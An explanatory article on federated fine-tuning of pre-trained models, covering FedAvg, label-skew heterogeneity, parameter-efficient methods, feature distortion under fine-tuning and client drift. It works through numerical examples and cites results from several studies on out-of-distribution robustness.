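# Federated fine-tuning and the loss of robustness to shifted data when clients differ

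## What are federated fine-tuning, data heterogeneity and out-of-distribution robustness?

Federated fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained machine-learning model to a new task using data held separately by several clients. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the copies into one model. This lets organisations train a model together when they cannot pool their records. The shared model may still perform poorly on data unlike the clients' own, and how well it performs on such data is called its out-of-distribution robustness. In *The Risk of Federated Learning to Skew Fine-Tuning Features*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that robustness falls as data heterogeneity, the difference between clients' data, increases. This is a single preprint, and most other evidence on the claim is indirect.

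Pre-training fits a model to a very large general dataset. RoBERTa-base, the language model that Du and colleagues used, learned from 160 GB of English text by filling in masked words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller labelled set for one task. For sentence classification, this set usually has 30,000 to 400,000 examples, according to Du and colleagues. The model has two parts. The encoder turns an input into features, a list of numbers that represents it, and the head turns those features into a prediction, such as "positive", "neutral" or "negative" for a product review. The encoder comes from pre-training, while the head is usually new and starts from random values.

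A single hospital or firm often has too few examples to fine-tune well, and law or competition stops it from sharing them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives as typical uses banks that train a shared fraud detector and hospitals that build a shared diagnostic model. Inc. Russia reported a recent case from drug discovery. AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, an open model that predicts how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together, on 20,167 confidential structures and exchanged only parameter updates. Apheris, the company that runs the network, reported in a press release (*AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*) that the share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52% and that the joint model beat every model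 fine-tuned by one partner alone. The work has not been peer reviewed.

Keeping data on the client does not guarantee privacy, because an update can leak information about the examples used to compute it. For a simple model that counts words, the update can show exactly which words a user typed.

### One round of FedAvg

That warning about typed words comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that introduced federated learning under that name. Its algorithm, FedAvg, is still the standard procedure. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

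1. The server picks some or all of the clients and broadcasts the current weights $\theta_t$ to them. In the first round of fine-tuning these are the pre-trained weights.
2. Each client $k$ trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples. It makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$, which comes to about $E n_k / B$ updates.
3. Each client uploads its new weights $\theta_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server averages the uploads, with each client's weights counting in proportion to its amount of data:

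$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold.

Suppose hospital A has 3,000 scans, hospital B has 1,000, and one model weight starts the round at 0.50. After local training, A returns 0.60 and B returns 0.40. The server computes 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55, whereas a plain average would have left the weight at 0.50. Dataset size also affects local training. With one pass over the data in batches of 50, A makes 60 updates and B makes 20, so A's weights will often move further from their starting values. The server repeats the calculation for every weight the clients send, then broadcasts the results to start the next round.

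If each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of their networks is exactly what one step of ordinary training on the pooled data would produce. With more local steps, this equality no longer holds, and clients with different data can move their copies in different directions. The common starting point, which FedAvg restores every round, also matters a great deal. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights and got a bad model. When the two networks shared a start, their average fitted the full training set better than either network alone.

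### How clients' data differ

Real clients' data differ more than they would if all the examples had been divided among the clients at random. The literature calls such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label and $P_i$ is the distribution of client $i$'s data.

Under label skew, clients have different proportions of each label, $P_i(y)$, but examples with the same label look alike across clients. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) illustrates this with handwritten digits, where one client has mostly "1"s and another almost only "4"s. Under input shift, or covariate shift, $P_i(x)$ differs but the right label for a given input does not. For example, one client's digits have thick strokes and another's have thin ones. Clients can also follow different labelling rules, so that $P_i(y \mid x)$ differs.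 In the survey's example, a client labels a picture of a "7" as "1". Avent and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which labels for sentiment vary with the person and the region.

These differences affect a shared model in different ways. One rule can correctly read digits written with both thick and thin strokes, so a single model could in principle serve everyone. But if two clients give the same input different labels, no single model can satisfy both unless it is also given the client's identity. Avent and colleagues add that clients may hold very different amounts of data, that things with the same label can look different from place to place (parked cars are snow-covered only in some parts of the country), and that real federations probably mix several of these effects.

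Most experiments create label skew, because it is easy to make from an existing dataset. They usually draw each client's label proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used Dir(α*p*), where *p* is the overall mix of labels. Each client's mix approaches *p* as α grows without limit, and is reduced to a single class as α approaches zero. Other papers, including *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), set the parameter for every class to α. With three equally common classes, α = 1 in the first method gives the same skew as α = 1/3 in the second, so the same α in two papers may not mean the same degree of skew.

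The table uses the version in which every class has the same parameter, α. It gives the expected label counts, calculated from the distribution and rounded, for a client with 1,000 examples from a three-class dataset. The most common label varies from client to client.

| α | Client's most common label | Next | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 425 | 325 | 250 |
| 1 | 610 | 280 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 890 | 100 | 10 |

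At α = 10 a client has many examples of every class, but at α = 0.1 nearly all of a typical client's examples have the same label. A model could score well on that client's data by always predicting that label.

*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses a variant of this method in which the random draw divides each label's examples among the clients, so clients differ in dataset size as well as label mix, and therefore also in their FedAvg weights. *FedNLP* (2021), a benchmark whose partitioning later text studies follow, extends the method to tasks without class labels, such as summarisation, by grouping texts by meaning and treating the groups as labels. The resulting split is also worth checking, because heterogeneity may not change evenly with α. *FedPETuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured the gaps between pairs of clients' label distributions and found them similar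 at α = 1 and α = 10 but large at α = 0.1.

A more basic limit of a Dirichlet split by label is that all the clients' examples come from one source. The split therefore imitates hospitals that see different proportions of each disease, but it provides little evidence about hospitals with different scanners.

### Data that no client has seen

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with examples from a source not used in fine-tuning. "Robustness" here means how well accuracy holds up on OOD data. The word can also mean resistance to deliberate attacks, which is a different property.

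The word "shift" is confusing because it refers both to differences among clients during training and to differences between the test data and everything the clients hold. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, calls the first cross-client shift and the second out-client shift. Either can occur without the other. Clients with identical mixes of product reviews may train a model that is then used on tweets, while very different clients may train a model that is used only on data like theirs. Du and colleagues varied the two independently. They divided the same Amazon reviews among clients in more and less even splits, then tested every resulting model on Amazon reviews and three other sources.

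Terms such as "global accuracy" blur the distinction between other clients' data and data from outside the federation. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025), each client fine-tunes the finished shared model once more on its own data, and global accuracy is the resulting model's average accuracy on all the other clients' test sets. This is a sensible measure of how much the model forgets about the rest of the federation, but not of its accuracy on an unseen source, because the other clients helped train the shared model. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which studies robot-control models, measures the two separately. It scores each shared model on all 40 simulated tasks, which the clients together trained on but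 of which each client saw fewer than half, and runs separate tests for shifts that appear only at evaluation.

Good federated results are often measured on in-distribution (ID) data. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), the software vendor Sherpa.ai found that federated fine-tuning on medical and financial questions beat training at a single institution and came close to pooled fine-tuning, meaning ordinary fine-tuning on all the data in one place. This finding is useful to a hospital deciding whether to join a federation, but the training and test questions came from the same four datasets, so it doesn't measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

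### What the clients train and send

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the encoder and the head, and each client uploads all of them every round. Each upload is about 124.6 million numbers for RoBERTa-base with a three-class head, and 7.24 GB for the largest robot policy that Duan and colleagues tested.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes most of the model. Clients receive the frozen part once, then train and send only a small set of parameters, which the server combines using the same weighted average.

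BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by its weight matrices. These biases are the only part of the encoder that clients send. Du and colleagues put the trained parameters at 0.53% of the model.

Adapter tuning inserts two small new layers, called adapters, in each block of the encoder. An adapter reduces the features to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and expands them back to their original size. Clients train and send the adapters, which make up 1.20% of the model by the same count.

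LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 768 × 768, it has 589,824 entries, but a rank-8 correction needs only 12,288, because *B* is 768 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 768. The *B* and *A* matrices that clients train and send total 0.71% of the model's parameters.

Prefix tuning places trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer of the encoder, where they act like extra words. Clients train and send the module that produces these vectors. The module's size is unclear because the preprint lists it as 1,031,424 parameters and as 8.27% of the model's parameters, but that count would be only 0.83%. The larger percentage fits the twelvefold saving in communication that Zhang and colleagues measured.

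Prompt tuning is a lighter variant of prefix tuning that adds trainable vectors only to the input. Clients train and send only these vectors.

A new classification task also requires training the head, whichever method the clients choose. PEFT leaves the encoder's original weights unchanged, but the features that reach the head can still change because biases, adapters, corrections and prefixes all alter what the encoder computes.

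### A loss compared with what?

The claim that federated fine-tuning loses robustness is incomplete without a baseline. Suppose a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is 62% before fine-tuning, 70% after pooled fine-tuning, 69% after federated fine-tuning with similar clients, and 65% after federated fine-tuning with very different clients. A paper could correctly report that the last model is three points better than the original, four points worse than the federated model with similar clients, or five points worse than the pooled model.

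The comparisons also point to different causes. Comparing with the model before fine-tuning measures the effect of fine-tuning as a whole. Part of a loss there may be feature distortion, a change to pre-trained features that fits the training data but harms accuracy elsewhere, with or without federation. This comparison isn't always possible, because a model such as RoBERTa with a new random head can't classify anything before fine-tuning. Comparing the same federated training at α = 10 and α = 0.1 isolates the effect of differences between clients, as long as the total data and training schedule stay fixed. It doesn't show whether federation with similar clients already reduces robustness. Testing that requires a comparison with pooled fine-tuning, with similar care over learning rates and training length on both sides.

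Pooled fine-tuning is also the baseline that real federations can least often run. The drug companies could compare their joint model with the original OpenFold3 and with each partner's own version, but a pooled run would have required them to share their structures, which they set out to avoid. Researchers who want that comparison mostly have to simulate the clients by splitting up a dataset that was already in one place.

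## Why can fine-tuning harm a pre-trained model even without federation?

Fine-tuning on pooled data can itself lower a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, so a federated model may do badly on new data for reasons unrelated to federation. The best-known explanation is feature distortion, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder to suit the kinds of input in the training data while the new, randomly initialized head is still poor. The finished head fits these changed features, but the features of other kinds of input have changed less, so the head does not suit them.

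The baseline here is linear probing, which trains only the head and leaves the pre-trained encoder unchanged. Fine-tuning "harms" a model if it gives lower OOD accuracy than linear probing, though the fine-tuned model can still benefit from pre-training. On Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs, OOD accuracy was 82.2% with linear probing, 77.8% with full fine-tuning, and 58.2% for a network trained from scratch.

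### An example with two inputs

Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$. The model computes $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where the sum in brackets is its only feature and $v$ is the head. Pre-training has found the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the model would match the true rule if $v$ were 1. Fine-tuning starts with $v = 0.5$, and every fine-tuning example has $x_2 = 0$.

Because $x_2$ is always zero, $b_2$ has no effect on the training error and stays at 1. The model's output, $v b_1 x_1$, is too small at the start, so $v$ and $b_1$ both grow. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, they grow at the rates

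$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = g\,v,$$

where $g$ is proportional to the remaining error, $1 - v b_1$. It follows that $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow by equal amounts, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$. The only positive values that meet both conditions are about $v = 0.83$ and $b_1 = 1.20$.

The model's response to $x_1$ is now correct, since 0.83 × 1.20 ≈ 1. Its response to $x_2$ is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 instead of 1, and no training example can reveal this mistake. Linear probing keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ at 1 and moves $v$ to 1, which gives the correct response to both inputs.

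Stopping early doesn't help here, because $v$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.83 and the response to $x_2$ is worse at every earlier moment. Continuing along the same path wouldn't help either. If $v$ reached 1, the conserved quantity would make $b_1$ equal to $\sqrt{1.75}$, or about 1.32, and the model would be wrong about $x_1$.

The size of the error depends on where the head starts:

| Starting $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Final $v$, the response to $x_2$ |
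|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

LP-FT trains the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model, because a head that starts at the right value leaves nothing for the encoder to correct.

### What the theorem proves

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for models of the form $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ turns $d$ inputs into $k$ features and the head $v$ weights those features. The true rule has the same form, with values $v_\star$ and $B_\star$. The theorem needs these assumptions:

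- The pre-trained encoder $B_0$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, once rotations of the features have been allowed for.
- The training inputs span a subspace of only $m$ dimensions, with $m < d - k$. The model has more freedom than the data can pin down.
- OOD inputs vary in every direction, including those that the training inputs lack.
- Training is gradient flow on the squared error, and it updates $v$ and $B$ together.

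Let $c$ be the cosine of the largest angle between the directions that the pre-trained features use and the directions missing from the training data. It is positive when no direction that the features use lies wholly within the training subspace. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|v_\star\|\right)}{(1+\|v_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

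$L_{\text{OOD}}$ is the mean squared error on OOD data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much those data vary in the direction where they vary least. The term $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how poorly the starting head $v_0$ aligns with the correct head $v_\star$.

The proof uses the same argument as the example. Fine-tuning does not change the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data, so the model can predict correctly on those inputs only if the head comes close to $v_\star$. But a general counterpart of $b_1^2 - v^2$ links changes in the head to changes in the encoder, so moving the head that far changes the features of the training inputs enough to make the predictions on them wrong.

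With perfect features ($\epsilon = 0$) and a badly aligned head, the bound stays above zero throughout training, whereas linear probing reaches zero OOD error under a mild condition on the training data. In a companion result, as the features $B_0$ approach the perfect features $B_\star$, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning. If the features have some error, fine-tuning has lower in-distribution (ID) error because it can adapt them to the training distribution and linear probing can't.

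The bound shows that an error exists, but it is a much weaker guide to the error's size. With 100 features, perfect pre-training, a head that starts at zero, $\|v_\star\| = 1$, OOD inputs with unit variance in every direction, and $c$ at its maximum of 1, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.025. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. With the other values unchanged, an encoder error $\epsilon$ above 0.025 makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. Real encoders are also non-linear, so experiments are needed to determine whether the harm is large enough to matter.

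### Accuracy on ten shifted datasets

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. Most of the models were ResNet-50s, but for ImageNet they used a vision transformer from CLIP, a family of models pre-trained to match images with captions. They chose the learning rate by ID validation accuracy and used OOD data only for the final test. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two rows are averages over all the datasets, including ImageNet.

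| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | Other subtypes of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (17 animal categories) | Other subtypes, such as polar bears for "bear" | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
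| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of six datasets | Same source (ID) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of six datasets | Ten shifted sources (OOD) | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet gave equally large gaps. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same objects as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, full fine-tuning scored 52.4% and linear probing 70.6%. But on ImageNetV2, a close replica of the original test set, full fine-tuning scored higher, with 71.5% against 69.7% for linear probing.

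Linear probing's average lead of seven points falls to about five when DomainNet is excluded. DomainNet is also a poor example of a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, since full fine-tuning did worse on the ID sketches too (84.5% against 89.4% for linear probing), perhaps because it had only about 20,000 training images. Still, linear probing won eight of the ten OOD tests, and the two exceptions are the ones where the test data closely resemble the training data.

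Choosing the learning rate and stopping point using OOD data, which a real user couldn't do, raised full fine-tuning's accuracy on OOD data to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way. So ordinary overtraining does not explain most of the gap.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the quality of the pre-trained features as well as the size of the shift. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a weaker pre-trained encoder, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on OOD data by 71% to 66%. When features are poor, the benefit of changing them can outweigh the distortion. This makes it hard to predict the distortion in the text experiment by Du and colleagues, because neither the theorem nor these image results show whether RoBERTa's features are good enough for an untouched encoder to do better than a fine-tuned one.

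Other pooled experiments have not found the same trade-off. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six image datasets and found that OOD robustness closely tracked accuracy. The trade-off in its title is between accuracy and resistance to deliberate attacks. The two findings need not conflict, because full fine-tuning also did better on both ID and OOD data in the CIFAR-10.1 test, where the shift was small.

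### How far features move

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory's prediction about features by measuring how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With LP-FT, the distances were almost twenty times smaller, at 0.0011 and 0.0009. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and two methods. The exception was full fine-tuning on the satellite images, where the average was 0.0487 for ID images and 0.0562 for OOD images.

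These measurements support a weaker claim than the linear theory makes. In the theory, features stay fixed in directions that the training data lack, but in Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones. This is unsurprising in a deep network, because images of sloth bears and polar bears pass through the same layers, so changing a layer for one changes it for the other. The large drop in movement under LP-FT is better evidence that the random head causes much of the change.

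*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) found the opposite order in models that predict the properties of molecules and materials from the positions of their atoms. Fine-tuning one such model, JMP-L, shifted the features of OOD data more than those of training or ID test data. Features that had separated different chemical elements before fine-tuning overlapped afterwards. Fine-tuning still beat training from scratch, but it improved accuracy by 16.9% on ID data and only 9.7% on OOD data. Features can evidently deteriorate without moving as the linear model predicts, so comparing how far ID and OOD features move is not a reliable test for distortion.

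### When a trained head is enough

LP-FT had the best average accuracy both ID and OOD in the 2022 experiments, and federated clients can use it too. But the proof that it avoids OOD error covers only perfect pre-trained features. In that case linear probing finds the exact answer, so every gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues call this a first-cut result, and they had no upper bound on the error for imperfect features.

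*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) identifies another reason why LP-FT changes features so little. It analyses classifiers with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's output as linear in small changes to its weights. Accurate predictions at the start of fine-tuning reduce the change in features, much as in the two-input example. But linear probing with the usual classification loss also makes the head's weights considerably larger, which reduces feature change too, because a smaller change in the features then produces the same change in the output.

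LP-FT can fail when the new task requires a feature that pre-training never supplied. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task whose labels depend on $m + 1$ features. The pre-trained network has $m of them, plus a spare unit that starts out tiny and points in a random direction. Linear probing finds the wrong head for the final task because it chooses weights for the old features that partly make up for the missing one. Full fine-tuning then has to change the head again, and the old features change with it.

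Their simulation used 20 pre-trained features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. To measure distortion, they refitted the head to the pre-training task and recorded the remaining error. LP-FT ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with the very small feature movements on Living-17. In the simulation, however, LP-FT did well in the first epochs and deteriorated later, as the model overfitted. Kumar and colleagues used ID validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so their runs may have ended before comparable damage built up. Most of their tasks may also have needed few features that the encoder lacked.

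Boursier and Flammarion got almost no distortion by training the head much faster than the encoder. This helps because the head reaches nearly the right value before the encoder changes much. In the two-input example, if $v$ learns ten times as fast as $b_1$, the conserved quantity becomes $b_1^2 - v^2/10$, and the final response to $x_2$ is 0.97. At a hundred times the speed, the response is 0.996.

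The network can still learn the missing feature when the head learns quickly. Each unit turns at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its starting size, so the tiny spare unit turns quickly while the pre-trained units barely move. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, in the limit of a very fast head and a very small spare unit, the network recovers the new feature from a number of examples proportional to $d$, however many features it already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of $md$ examples. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to one another and that $d$ is large compared with $m^2$, though the simulation relaxed the first assumption.

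Penalising the encoder's distance from its pre-trained weights also kept distortion low in the simulation. Both remedies gave much better test results than LP-FT or full fine-tuning, but needed more training epochs. On the Living-17 image dataset, however, LP-FT beat both a distance penalty and a faster-learning head. This result matters more for practice because it comes from a real network and a real shift. The simulated test inputs came from the training distribution, so the simulation shows how well old features are kept but does not directly measure OOD accuracy.

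### The influence of pre-training

How readily features change during fine-tuning also depends on choices made before pre-training. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of a simplified linear network after pre-training and fine-tuning. Depending on the size of the network's initial weights, fine-tuning may leave the features nearly fixed, change them largely independently of what pre-training produced, or reuse and refine them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers than in the later ones favour reuse with refinement, which works best when the new task needs a subset of the old features. Initial weight sizes also affected image classifiers and small transformers in the paper's experiments. The theory concerns accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so it applies only indirectly to shifted data, but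 it suggests that fine-tuning need not distort features by a fixed amount.

Kumar and colleagues expected that the better a model's pre-trained features, the more fine-tuning would lose relative to linear probing. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, using ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of related but distinct image datasets. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on one dataset and test it on all the others to measure how much of its original robustness the model keeps.

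In the September 2025 version of their preprint, fine-tuning reduced robustness across the pre-trained models. Continual-learning methods, which aim to preserve old abilities while a model learns a new task, reduced the loss but did not remove it. After fine-tuning on small datasets, models pre-trained on the largest collections, such as the roughly two billion captioned images of LAION-2B, lost more robustness than models with less pre-training. They also ended up less robust in absolute terms. This second result is more worrying for anyone choosing a model, because a model that starts out more robust can lose more and still end up ahead.

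In CLIP models and their fine-tuned variants, the damage grew with the amount of pre-training data. Hwang and colleagues did not see this collapse in the models pre-trained on labelled images, so a large pre-training set cannot be the whole cause. Feature distortion is one possible explanation for the CLIP results, but a fall in accuracy alone does not show that it is the cause.

An earlier study, *On the Connection Between Pre-Training Data Diversity and Robustness*, found that most changes to the pre-training labels or images barely altered the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy when models classified animals in wildlife photographs. Its pre-training sets came from the labelled collections ImageNet and iNaturalist, and ImageNet-RIB shows no collapse for models pre-trained with labels either. The studies also measure different things, because a model can lose a lot of OOD accuracy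 during fine-tuning and still fit the usual relationship between ID and OOD accuracy if its ID accuracy is low too.

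## What do differences between clients add to the damage?

Pooled fine-tuning can distort features by itself, so federation is responsible only for what it adds to that damage. It adds nothing when every client takes part in every round and makes one plain gradient step on all its data, because FedAvg then matches pooled training. With step size $\eta$ and client $k$'s average loss $F_k$, the server's weighted average is

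$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(\theta_t - \eta\nabla F_k(\theta_t)\bigr) = \theta_t - \eta\nabla F(\theta_t),$$

where $F = \sum_k (n_k/n)F_k$ is the loss on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FedSGD. However much the clients differ, the federated model therefore distorts its features exactly as much as a pooled model trained the same way.

Any extra damage has to come from breaking one of those conditions. Clients may train longer between averages, some may skip a round, or their optimizers may keep a state that rescales the gradients. Mini-batches also add random noise, but they do that in pooled training too.

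### Client drift in a model with one weight

The calculations here are illustrations, not measurements. Two clients hold equal amounts of data and train a single weight $\theta$. Their losses are

$$\tfrac12(\theta-0)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\cdot 9(\theta-10)^2.$$

The first client's loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$ and the second's at $\theta = 10$, but the second's curves nine times as sharply. The optimum on the pooled data is 9, where the gradient $\theta + 9(\theta-10)$ is zero. If each client trains to convergence before reporting, the server averages 0 and 10 to get 5. Further rounds don't help, because each client converges to its own optimum again and the average is still 5.

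This is client drift, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, describe as a pull towards the average of the clients' optima and away from the optimum for all the data. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, worked out the intermediate cases for quadratic losses. With $K$ local steps, a round of FedAvg is equivalent to one gradient step on an altered loss, in which a client's curvature $a$ becomes

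$$\frac{1-(1-\eta a)^K}{\eta}.$$

The table applies this to the two clients with a step size of 0.1. The last column gives the fraction of the distance to the resting point that remains after one more round.

| Local steps per round | First client's effective curvature | Second client's effective curvature | Resting point | Distance left after a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
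| 2 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 30% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 17% |
| 50 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.3% |

The second client almost reaches its optimum in two steps and then barely moves, while the first keeps moving. Long local training therefore gives the two clients nearly equal influence, although an error of the same size adds nine times as much loss for the second client. It also makes the model settle faster, which is why Charles and Konečný treat drift as quick convergence to a worse point. Cutting the step size to 0.01 with ten local steps brings the settling point back up to 8.6, but 65% of the distance to that point then remains after each round.

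Partial participation causes a different kind of harm. At the pooled optimum of 9, the clients' gradients are 9 and −9, which cancel when both clients report. If only one reports, a single step of size 0.1 moves the model to 8.1 or 9.9. The model therefore keeps moving around the optimum even with one local step per round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a convergence bound that has a separate term for this error.

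Optimizer state matters because Adam, a common choice for fine-tuning, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Its first step from a fresh state is therefore almost the same length whether the gradient is large or small. Suppose two clients, with optima at 0 and 10, start from the same point in between, reset Adam every round and take one step. They would move the same distance in opposite directions, so their average would never leave the starting point, whereas Adam on the pooled data would move toward 9.

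### When drift is small

The example depends on unequal curvature. If both losses had a curvature of 1, the pooled optimum and the average of the clients' optima would both be 5, and local training could go on indefinitely without bias. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) generalize this point in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* by starting every client at the pooled optimum, letting it train locally, and measuring how far the averaged model moves. In the example, five local steps would move it from 9 to 7.7. With equally curved quadratic losses it doesn't move at all, and in a linear model whose clients share one labelling rule the movement shrinks to zero as the number of clients grows. Wang and colleagues found this movement to be close to zero on many realistic federated datasets.

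Karimireddy and colleagues, however, proved that there are losses for which FedAvg with two or more local steps is slow even with full participation and exact gradients. That is a worst case, so the two results are compatible. It is less clear which better describes a Dirichlet split by label. The shared labelling rule holds only approximately in such a split, because clients agree about clear-cut examples but not ambiguous ones. A client whose reviews are 90% positive is right to guess "positive" for an ambiguous review, while a client with mostly negative reviews is right to guess "negative".

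Drift is also defined relative to the pooled training data, so it could either raise or lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. If the best value of the weight for an outside hospital were 6, a model that had drifted to 5 would work better there than one at the pooled optimum of 9.

### What averaging cancels

Averaging can also shrink the update. Suppose $C$ clients return updates of equal length that are all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, their sum is $\sqrt{C}$ times as long as one client's update, so their average is $1/\sqrt{C}$ times as long. With 16 clients, the average is a quarter as long as one client's update.

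Now suppose each update also has a part of length 3 that all the clients share, besides its own part of length 4. After averaging over 16 clients, the shared part still has length 3, but the client-specific parts average to length 1, so the shared part rises from 36% of the squared length to 90%. If the distortion of the features comes from the client-specific parts, averaging reduces it, and Duan and colleagues consider a regularizing effect of this kind for robot policies. But averaging also divides by 16 anything useful that only one client's data can provide, including what the model learns about a label that no other client has.

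Measured updates look somewhat like this. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) trained networks from scratch with 50 clients per round and found that the clients' updates became nearly orthogonal after a few rounds. The evidence for fine-tuning is more limited. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) compares the LoRA updates of two clients with different label mixes on four language-understanding tasks and finds that their cosine similarity stays low across the transformer's layers. The paper takes this as a sign that no single direction can suit both clients, which is the pessimistic interpretation of low similarity.

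I would not expect the geometry alone to decide between these readings. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, measure disagreement with a ratio they call drift diversity,

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i \|m_i\|^2}{\left\|\sum_i m_i\right\|^2},$$

where $m_i$ is client $i$'s update. For ten identical updates $\xi$ is 0.1, for ten orthogonal updates of equal length it is 1, and it grows without limit as the updates cancel. In the two-client example with one local step, $\xi$ is infinite exactly at the pooled optimum, where the model ought to stay. High diversity can mean harmful conflict or a finished job.

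### Which layers disagree

Under label skew, clients' models differ most in the classifier. In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a seven-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients at α = 0.1. They compared each layer's outputs across the clients' models on the same test images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. Similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the classifier. Each client's classifier weights had also grown larger for the labels that were common in its data. Li and colleagues also found that the last layers diverged in a larger network, while the early layers behaved much as they did with nearly identical clients.

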